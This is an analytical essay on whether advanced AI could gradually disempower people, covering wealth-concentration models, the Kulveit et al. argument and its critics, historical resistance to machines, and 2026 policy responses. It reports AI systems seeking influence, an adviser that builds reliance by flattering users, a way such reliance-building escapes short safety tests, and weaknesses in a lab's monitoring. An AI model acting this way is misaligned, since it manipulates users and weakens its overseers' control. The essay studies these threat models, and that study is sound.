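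One view is that the distribution of wealth would stop changing. Today, a talented person with little money can overtake a rich rival, because the rival can't reliably hire the best workers, who are scarce, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. After full automation, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best AI worker as they wanted. People without capital would have nothing to sell that a machine couldn't supply more cheaply, so the families that were rich at that point might stay rich indefinitely.

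Even if people could no longer rise through work, existing fortunes would not stay in proportion to one another. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, one growing at 5% a year and the other at 4% because its owner spends more. After 100 years, the first fortune makes up 72% of their combined wealth, and after 500 years 99%. In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey similarly conjectured that the most patient people would eventually own all the capital. Wealth would therefore drift in one direction, because selection favours the owners who save the most.

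Luck can also concentrate wealth. If both fortunes grew at the same average rate but each had independent yearly shocks of about 15%, the larger one would typically hold about 81% of their combined wealth after a century. Luck would then matter more than a one-percentage-point difference in growth rates, and nobody could predict who would benefit. The effect would mostly disappear if both owners held the same broad mix of assets.

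The assets that earn the most would probably change as well. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce, then no more than other capital once people have built enough of it. Land and minerals would keep their value for longer because nobody can make more of them. Owners of data centres might therefore do best at first and later fall behind landowners. Ownership could change considerably even if everyone without capital remained unable to acquire any.

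Inheritance and taxes work against concentration. If two heirs divide a fortune every 30 years, each heir's part shrinks by the equivalent of 2.3% a year, which more than cancels a one-point advantage in annual growth over an undivided fortune. If a government took 1% of both fortunes every year and gave each owner half of the proceeds, the faster-growing fortune would settle at about 70% of the total instead of approaching 100%, as long as the government kept collecting the tax.

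### Governments, tastes and artificial owners

These models don't cover whether governments would keep collecting such a tax. Most also assume that property rights remain secure even if wages fall to a hundredth of income and most people have little left to lose. Wang and Wong calculate that an optimal subsidy for jobs at risk from AI would raise welfare by 26.6% at first and by more than 50% in the long run, but they don't model whether voters or officials would choose it.

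People's preferences are also fixed in the models, although the demand for human work may depend on them. In the example with 100 units of capital, if machines can do everything but people insist on human workers for 10% of tasks, the wage is about 30. If a later generation insists on them for only 5%, the wage falls to about 19 and the labour share drops from 55% to 22%. At 1%, workers earn hardly more than machines. Tastes could also move the other way, with handmade goods or human teachers becoming more popular as machine-made alternatives get cheaper. An economy could therefore keep drifting long after its technology stops changing.

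The models treat AI as capital that people own, not as an owner of capital. But an AI-managed foundation or company could reinvest everything it earned and have no heirs. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital earns 40% a year after wear and tear, and households spend part of this, so their wealth grows by 18% a year. A fund that spent nothing would grow by 40%. If it started with 1% of all capital, it would own half after about 27 years, unless its growth drove down returns or governments intervened.

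## Would institutions still serve people once AI does most of the work?

A tax that spread AI wealth would help people only as long as governments kept collecting it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people today largely because they need people to function, and AI would remove that dependence one task at a time. They call the resulting loss of human influence *gradual disempowerment*.

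### The argument

The argument has six claims and starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People maintain this *alignment* explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly when an institution has to look after them because it relies on their work. A city with human bus drivers must pay them enough to live on and keep the streets safe enough for them to reach the depot, even if no driver ever votes. If the city automates its buses, it no longer needs the drivers and they can no longer strike, so both kinds of alignment weaken.

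The other three claims are about how this could become a catastrophe. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI would help them do so more effectively. Failures in one institution would spread to others. If economies, states and cultures all moved away from what people want, people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to feed themselves.

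In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and most consumers can spend because they or someone in their family has worked. Companies therefore mostly make what workers and their families want. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have more reason to supply whoever still had money, including businesses run by AI. The shift away from human workers could begin before AI can do their jobs. A student who expects AI to read X-rays within ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist, and once few people train, hospitals have to use AI.

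Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people's spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, people spend 2.7 times as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen to 1.6%. If land prices have risen as fast as the economy, they can buy only about 2% as much land as before, even if films and medicines have become much cheaper. Relative disempowerment could therefore turn into absolute disempowerment for anyone who didn't already own land.

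The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less by neglecting its schools. If its police and soldiers were automated, it would no longer have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to propose laws, draft them and explain existing ones.

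Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. In a mild early example from Kulveit and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody character called Sydney in 2023. Users shared its conversations widely and newspapers reported on them. The conversations and articles became training data, and a few lines of instruction can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

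### When one failure feeds another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on a healthy government to repair a failing economy can shift the burden onto the government instead of removing it. If a government paid everyone an income from taxes on AI profits, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the state for all their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Businesses can also influence government, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes.

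The links between institutions could also help them recover, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the economy and the state have moved equally far from what people want. Each year, voters, courts and customers correct 10% of each institution's deviation, but spillover adds 5% of the other institution's deviation. Both deviations then shrink by 5% a year. If the spillover is 15%, they grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years. Automation could plausibly strengthen the spillover and weaken the correction. Kulveit and colleagues show how runaway drift could happen, but they don't estimate either rate or show how likely such drift is.

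### Drift that ends in a trap

On this view, society drifts in one direction, as selection pushes it away from human preferences until it reaches a condition from which people cannot recover. This prediction depends on the premise that institutions serve people mainly because they need people. If laws, habits or shared values would keep institutions serving people anyway, replacing workers with AI would do much less harm.

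The trap also depends on the premise that people who have lost influence have no realistic means of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats losing influence and losing the means to regain it as separate conditions, and notes that dependence on AI need not lead to either. A country may be unable to run its power grid without AI while its parliament can still decide who operates the grid and for whose benefit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how people could lose such a choice as they lose the skills needed to take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that if every realistic means of regaining influence were permanently lost, people could keep formal authority but have no real influence.

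A decline can continue without ever reaching zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models one form of dependence on people, the use of workers' savings to finance investment. If relying on those savings always carries a net cost above some minimum, this reliance falls to zero in a finite time. If the cost shrinks toward zero as reliance falls, reliance may decline forever without disappearing. For example, a share that falls by 5 percentage points a year from 100% reaches zero after 20 years, while one that loses 5% of its remaining value each year is still about 8% after 50 years. People may be able to build on that remaining share.

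The decline may not be gradual either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines. In the model, firms with mixed teams reduce their human share gradually, but if every firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once. People would get less warning of such a change, but they would almost certainly notice it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

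### Forerunners and related arguments

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in "What failure looks like". Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, so society could get better at raising reported profits or satisfaction scores while becoming less able to improve what those numbers are meant to represent. Christiano also expected some AI systems to develop a tendency to expand their own influence, which could end in a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could cause people to lose control even if AI systems don't seek influence.

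In 2021, Andrew Critch described processes that continue no matter which agents carry them out. If one company refuses to automate its management, another takes its place, so persuading or fixing any single company changes little. His main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and gradually stop needing people as workers or customers. In 2024, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal judgement and isn't derived from data.

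In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of *accumulative risk* (2024), many smaller AI harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In the earlier trap model, this means the yearly chance of entering the trap rises over time. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, the total risk is about 5% after ten years and 73% after fifty, so a safe first decade would be little evidence that later decades will be safe. Gradual disempowerment requires no triggering event, and public services could work well throughout.

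Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies with AGI would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people and would stop doing so, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens. They expect companies first to stop hiring beginners and then to lay off increasingly senior staff. Drago had earlier compared AGI to coal and oil because developing it takes great wealth and a few organisations would control it. In Drago and Laine's account, a small elite could stay in power indefinitely, while Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also expects AGI to threaten democratic institutions if it concentrates the world economy, but he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

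### Governments that live on oil

Oil-funded governments are the closest test we have of whether states neglect citizens whose work they don't need. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other differences. But bad government may itself make a country dependent on oil, by causing its other industries to fail. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make governments more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries. Foreign companies had kept much of the money before then, so oil would be expected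 to have had little effect on how governments treated their citizens.

Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems. In Colombia, Luis Martínez compared municipalities that collected more property tax after officials updated land values with municipalities that received more royalties when the world oil price rose. Extra tax revenue improved local public services more than extra royalties did. This supports the idea that governments work harder for people who fund them. But these municipalities kept holding elections, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would lose power permanently.

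*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway as an exception, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy with strong trade unions when it discovered its first large oil field in 1969, and Norwegians still work and pay high taxes. Its experience suggests that established institutions can survive sudden wealth, but not that they could survive if the country no longer needed workers. Botswana, a much poorer country, is another exception, having held regular elections since 1966 while relying heavily on diamonds.

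Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 its governor cut the dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000, to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election, and the candidate who won had promised larger payments. Alaskans could still punish politicians for cutting the dividend, but part of their income now depended on those politicians' decisions.

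Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need. Foreigners make up more than 90% of Qatar's workforce but can't vote, and enslaved people in the American South were essential to the economy but had no political power. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes giving every citizen a key to a share of computing power, which people could withhold much as workers can withhold labour. A government may also treat people generously without needing their work. Qatar's citizens are a small minority who live comfortably, with free health care and secure government jobs. But they have little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment.

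Pensioners are stronger evidence that people can keep political influence without working. Since 2011 Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. It froze most working-age benefits between 2016 and 2020, although many recipients had jobs. In a 2003 study based on decades of American surveys, the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older people became more politically active as Social Security grew, and that many wrote to Congress when politicians threatened to cut it. Rising education among older people explains part of the trend, but it doesn't explain the response to threatened cuts as easily.

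*How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will use their political power against AI, since they will still be able to elect representatives and pass regulations. This challenges the claim that explicit control would weaken. Pensioners, who vote but no longer work, are a limited precedent because they live alongside a working majority whose taxes the government needs and who expect to retire one day. If everyone stopped working, people would have to protect themselves by voting, without the support of that majority. Still, people can take part less without losing control. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't direct the surgeon, for example, but she chose the operation and can sue if it goes wrong.

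### Would everyone lose power, or everyone except the owners?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, makes the most detailed objection to the paper. He argues that even if wages vanish, humans will by default still own the machines. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. He expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated, but sees little reason for humanity as a whole to lose them unless AI is *misaligned*, meaning it doesn't pursue what the people it works for want. He guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

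This objection is to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power. Much of the argument about states still stands, because Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to care about ordinary citizens. Someone who owned no machines might notice little difference between humanity as a whole losing power and only ordinary citizens losing it.

Jan Kulveit replied that formal ownership may stop giving people real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy therefore shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is a poor example of losing power unnoticed.

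Owners can also lose their position through technological change. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution far richer than most entrepreneurs but still lost ground to them. Spreading investments across the economy would help owners avoid this, but in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. This restriction hurts ordinary investors more than it helps AI systems, so it is better evidence for concentrated ownership than for everyone losing power.

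### Loyal advisers in a race

AI systems that were loyal to their users could warn them if they were losing control. Davidson finds it hard to see why the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would ignore such warnings. If everyone also had an equally capable AI representative to invest and bargain for them, people who saved as much as others might keep roughly their present share of wealth and influence.

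The paper's reply is that good advice doesn't stop a race between the people who receive it. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year if both keep people in charge and 8 if both give AI full control. If only one gives AI full control, it earns 12 and its rival earns 5. A loyal adviser would correctly tell each company to hand over control, because the company would earn 12 instead of 10 if its rival kept people in charge, and 8 instead of 5 if its rival didn't. Both would then earn 8 instead of 10, as both would have known beforehand. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, likewise predicts that people will keep giving power to AI systems that obey their users.

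Advisers could still help by arranging a binding agreement. In this example, the agreement would be worthwhile if monitoring cost each company less than 2 a year. Davidson also points out that the same rivals would meet repeatedly. A company that broke the agreement would gain 2 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year, so it should comply if it gives each year's earnings at least half the weight of the previous year's. Agreement would be harder among hundreds of companies. In a deliberately strong version of the opposing case, Davidson adds that countries might refuse to let rivals inspect their AI systems, so nobody could check whether the others were keeping their promises. The main disagreement is probably over how much an agreement would cost, and there is no good estimate of that.

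Calling an AI system "loyal" also leaves open whom it is loyal to. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and thinks officials might end up merely approving its decisions. If the AI served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers could work on correcting it. His objection is strongest if the researchers succeed before competition makes it too hard to slow down.

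Companies may not sell loyal advisers, since customers may prefer flattery. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk but gains influence as people get used to following it. If ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, next round's share is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the advice builds it. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a share that starts at zero rises to about 54% after ten rounds and approaches two-thirds in the long run.

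An adviser rewarded for approval builds reliance only if it has enough time to benefit. In one of Oberman's examples, the most rewarding strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a safety test with shorter sessions would miss the problem. Erasing the memory of the interaction often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and limiting the adviser's influence reduces how much control people can lose, but neither restores control already lost. These results challenge the assumption that advice is safe because people can ignore it. They don't rule out a helpful adviser that pursues its user's interests.

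Real conversations give some reason to doubt that people's approval shows AI is serving them well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for such harm. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they work faster, and their members defer to AI on what to value, important work could move away from human values even while a person signs off on every decision.

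## Would people notice and correct course?

People who saw that they were losing influence might organise to win it back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment overlook this. He says these accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so they portray a society that slides into catastrophe with little resistance.

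Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, so this objection is only partly fair. They answer "not necessarily" and conclude that correction would probably fail, because pressure on one institution would spread to the others that might have corrected it. But they say little about strikes, riots or new political movements, except that AI could weaken or suppress them.

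### How society might push back

People act on what they believe a technology will do, which can change the outcome. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believe it and act to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička adds that when companies lay people off, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause.

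He expects people to organise on both sides. People who make a living from AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, would defend it, while people who had lost work or independence would oppose it. Many of the opponents would be highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier displaced workers did. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI.

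Personal relationships with AI could also divide people. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such attachments may want to protect AI. Others may feel that AI is taking away a freedom they value and try to get it back, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

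Reactions would also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's welfare states could absorb job losses more easily than the United States, while China's Communist Party could control the use of AI and public debate about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply, which is that countries that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens might become weaker than countries that didn't.

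Small differences in people's willingness to join can determine whether a protest spreads. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter instead waits for two, only the first person riots, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

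Jedlička's main idea is the *social singularity*, a break in how society behaves, caused by people's expectation of advanced AI. It occurs when people react to AI that doesn't yet exist strongly enough to redirect how they develop, use or govern the technology. Protests and regulatory delays aren't enough by themselves. A social singularity could come before any abrupt change in AI, and might even prevent the AI that people feared.

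On this view, automation could advance smoothly for decades and then reverse within a few years. One country might ban AI from many jobs after a revolt, while another might crush a similar revolt and automate faster than before. Countries might eventually settle into different stable states, but nobody could predict which from the technology alone.

The theory is hard to test, because decades of calm, a successful revolt and a failed one would all be consistent with it. Jedlička accepts that he hasn't specified when each mechanism would decide the outcome. Past cases can at least show whether resistance changed how widely people used a technology or only the terms of its use, such as pay and working hours.

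### Machine-breakers, factory laws and unions

The Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North who began breaking machines in 1811, may have delayed some machines in some towns, but they did not change the course of mechanisation. Many of Nottinghamshire's knitters objected less to the machines than to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with untrained workers. Yorkshire's wool finishers wanted to keep out machines that would replace them. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Britain had about 2,400 power looms that year, 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833.

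Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots, which began in Kent in 1830. They destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken over the work that supported them through the winter. The courts tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and sent almost 500 to Australia. But many farmers gave up their machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Machine threshing became normal in much of southern England only around mid-century. The rioters therefore changed the course of mechanisation within months, and the effect lasted perhaps twenty years. Cheap labour in the region probably helped, because farmers lost little by going back to threshing by hand.

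The riots may have affected politics more than farming. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, which helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832. The act did not give most of the labourers the vote. The episode is probably the closest historical parallel to a social singularity, although the labourers were reacting to machines that already existed.

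Factory laws changed working conditions in Britain's mechanised mills, but this took decades. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day, but left enforcement to local magistrates, who mostly ignored the law. In 1833 it banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed four inspectors for the whole country. Women and teenagers won a ten-hour day in 1847. Mill owners kept installing machines throughout those 45 years.

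Unions took even longer to become secure. Parliament banned them in 1799, lifted most of the ban in 1824 and gave them full legal recognition in 1871. They won better pay and shorter hours, but in at least one case their strength encouraged automation. After strikes by skilled cotton spinners in the 1820s, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would make them less dependent on those workers. He had a fully automatic version by 1830. But spinners kept control of the new machines for the rest of the century, partly because their unions were strong.

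Reformers and unions could survive decades of defeats because British industry needed more workers as it grew. If a campaign failed, they could try again in the next decade with more members and, after 1867, more voters.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They were responding to a danger before it arrived, as Jedlička's theory predicts. John Schulman, another signatory, hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In Granovetter's crowd, this would mean showing each person how many others were ready to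 act.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can favour a slowdown that applies to everyone and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself. The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.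 This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that competition can prevent people from correcting a danger they clearly see.

Companies paused some training after security incidents involving their own AI systems. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that pause lasted two weeks. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

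OpenAI paused again in September after another incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened security and blocked internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the pause lasted 11 days. Outside evaluators had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and they had not verified the company's fixes when The Straits Times published its report. The companies acted quickly, but they resumed training after changing the conditions under which they did it.

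### Governments pull in different directions

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" it, and he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. As of 3 December, the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast companies develop AI or how much work it takes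 over.

The president also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge their laws. Some states increasingly regulated AI anyway (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which requires annual independent audits of how the developers of the most advanced models manage safety (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). He said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California and New York already had such laws.

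Colorado, by contrast, weakened its AI law before it took effect. The state had passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that it replaced the law in May 2026. The new law drops the yearly impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI plays a significant part in important decisions about them, and offer a human review of unfavourable ones where commercially reasonable. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

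The EU's AI Act of 2024 gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the EU delayed the act's rules for many high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delayed rules bear most directly on gradual automation, because they apply to the organisations that use AI as well as the companies that build it.

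Voters have been clearer than governments. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and some only required approval or changed zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

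Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. A Republican pollster told Mills's magazine that AI drove only 1% of votes, whereas CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings can be true, since a voter can consider many issues important and still choose a candidate mainly because of the cost of living.

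Congress may now act, but it will struggle to do so without the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, normally 290 and 67 votes, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans are interested. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) covered a letter in which members of both parties urged a response to "warning shots" from AI, and a new cross-party caucus plans to help write laws. One bill under revision would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of early December, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

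Jedlička's theory fits much of this. People noticed a danger, organised against it and met organised opposition, and neighbouring governments moved in opposite directions. But nothing in 2026 amounts to a social singularity by his definition, because companies are still building more capable AI and giving it more work.

### Can correction keep up with dependence?

People can correct a harm only if they notice it. The 2026 incidents were easy to notice because each had a date and a company responsible. There is no comparable event when a company stops hiring beginners, and the young people it would have hired may never know they were affected. People may still notice a general loss of control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills's magazine that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control" and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. This feeling resembles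 reactance, but it gives lawmakers little idea of what to fix.

Someone also has to be able to act on a large enough scale. Towns can reject data centres because they control local land use, but companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

Finally, people have to correct course before they depend too heavily on AI to do it. Suppose their bargaining power halves every ten years, and a reform needs at least a quarter of what they started with. They then have 20 years to get it. Britain's reformers would have been too late, because their law of 1802 achieved little until someone enforced it, and they waited 31 years for factory inspectors. Illinois passed its audit law less than four years after ChatGPT came out, but that law may also achieve little until someone enforces it. If bargaining power grows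 instead, as it did for British workers over the nineteenth century, there is no deadline.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the public's ability to correct course to shrink as workers lose the power to strike and companies gain money to spend on politics. Governments might also use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. Companies would try harder to get round restrictions that cost them more income. The 2026 US midterms are some evidence against the point about money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. But that was one election, in a country where people still do most of the work.

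The two sides disagree about how much opposition will achieve. If society is losing its capacity to correct course, equally strong opposition should produce fewer enforced rules, and take longer to produce them, as AI takes over more of the work. If Jedlička is right, opposition should grow with the harm and keep changing what companies and governments do.

The time between majority opposition to a use of AI and a fall in that use would be a better measure of whether people correct course than the number of protests or new laws. People may stay quiet because they are content or because protest has become useless, and Colorado's experience shows that counting new laws would not settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how well democratic processes influence outcomes, what share of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how much AI takes part in lobbying. If voters'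 influence declined most where AI made the most decisions, that would support their view. The successes of 2026 don't count against their view, because they think people can still intervene now.

Data centres allow a small test before automation is widespread. Some places, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, already get a large share of their tax revenue from them. Researchers could track whether residents of such places who turn against data centres can still block new ones once the local budget depends on them. If they can, financial dependence alone weakens residents' control less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. If officials keep approving new data centres against the wishes of most voters, and do so more often as the revenue grows, dependence is probably weakening that control.

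## Where would competition and cultural change take values?

Residents who vote against a data centre are defending things they already value, such as quiet streets or cheap electricity, but those values can change over generations. Children reject some of what their parents taught them, people copy neighbours and celebrities, and some groups grow faster than others. AI adds another way for values to change, because a company that likes how one AI system behaves can run a million copies of it.

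Some researchers worry that selection among values will be too strong, so that only values that help their holders expand survive. Others worry that it is already too weak, so that values drift and societies lose habits they need. Both groups could be right about different parts of society, since companies may compete fiercely while norms about marriage face little competition.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

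Suppose 1% of a population belongs to groups that value growth above everything else, and these groups grow 1% more per generation than the rest. The ratio of growth-seekers to others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 1% each generation, so they make up half of the population after n generations, where 1.01^n = 99 and n ≈ 462. At 25 years per generation, this takes about 11,500 years, roughly the time since people first cultivated cereals. After the first 2,500 years, growth-seekers are still only 2.7% of the population.

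The length of a generation matters as much as the size of the advantage. If the growth-seekers were AI systems that developers replaced every month, 462 generations would take less than 40 years, so an advantage too small to matter in human history could decide which AI systems prevail in that time.

A tax on expansion can slow this process or reverse it. If the tax reduced the growth-seekers' numbers by 0.5% per generation, their share would take 931 generations to reach half. If it reduced them by 2%, their share would halve every 68 generations. Society would have to keep collecting the tax, because the growth-seekers' advantage would return as soon as collection stopped.

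Secure borders would stop growth-seekers from displacing other groups, but only in territory that someone already owns. Suppose the world consists of 100 full regions of equal size, the growth-seekers hold one of them, and nobody can invade or migrate. Their share stays at 1% however fast they would like to grow. But if there are another 100 empty regions and the growth-seekers reach all of them first, they end up with 101 regions out of 200.

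### When only growth pays

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how competition could eliminate what people care about while technology kept advancing. He imagined human minds running as software that could copy itself quickly and outsource its functions to specialised programs. A mind might first outsource its arithmetic, then its planning, and eventually everything else. If the resulting collection of programs was not conscious, society could be extremely productive with nobody to benefit. In his other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except dull work, because those that spend time on music or friendship earn less and make fewer copies of themselves.

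Evolution could take away people's love of music and jokes, even though it produced that love. Bostrom's explanation is that such pleasures may have helped our ancestors show off qualities that are hard to fake. If employers and allies could inspect a mind's abilities directly, showing off would be pointless. He concluded that preventing this loss might require worldwide coordination.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but that human values might still be able to compete. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their child, the guard's work serves the parent's love for the child. AI systems could serve human values in the same way, if people can build AI that reliably pursues those values.

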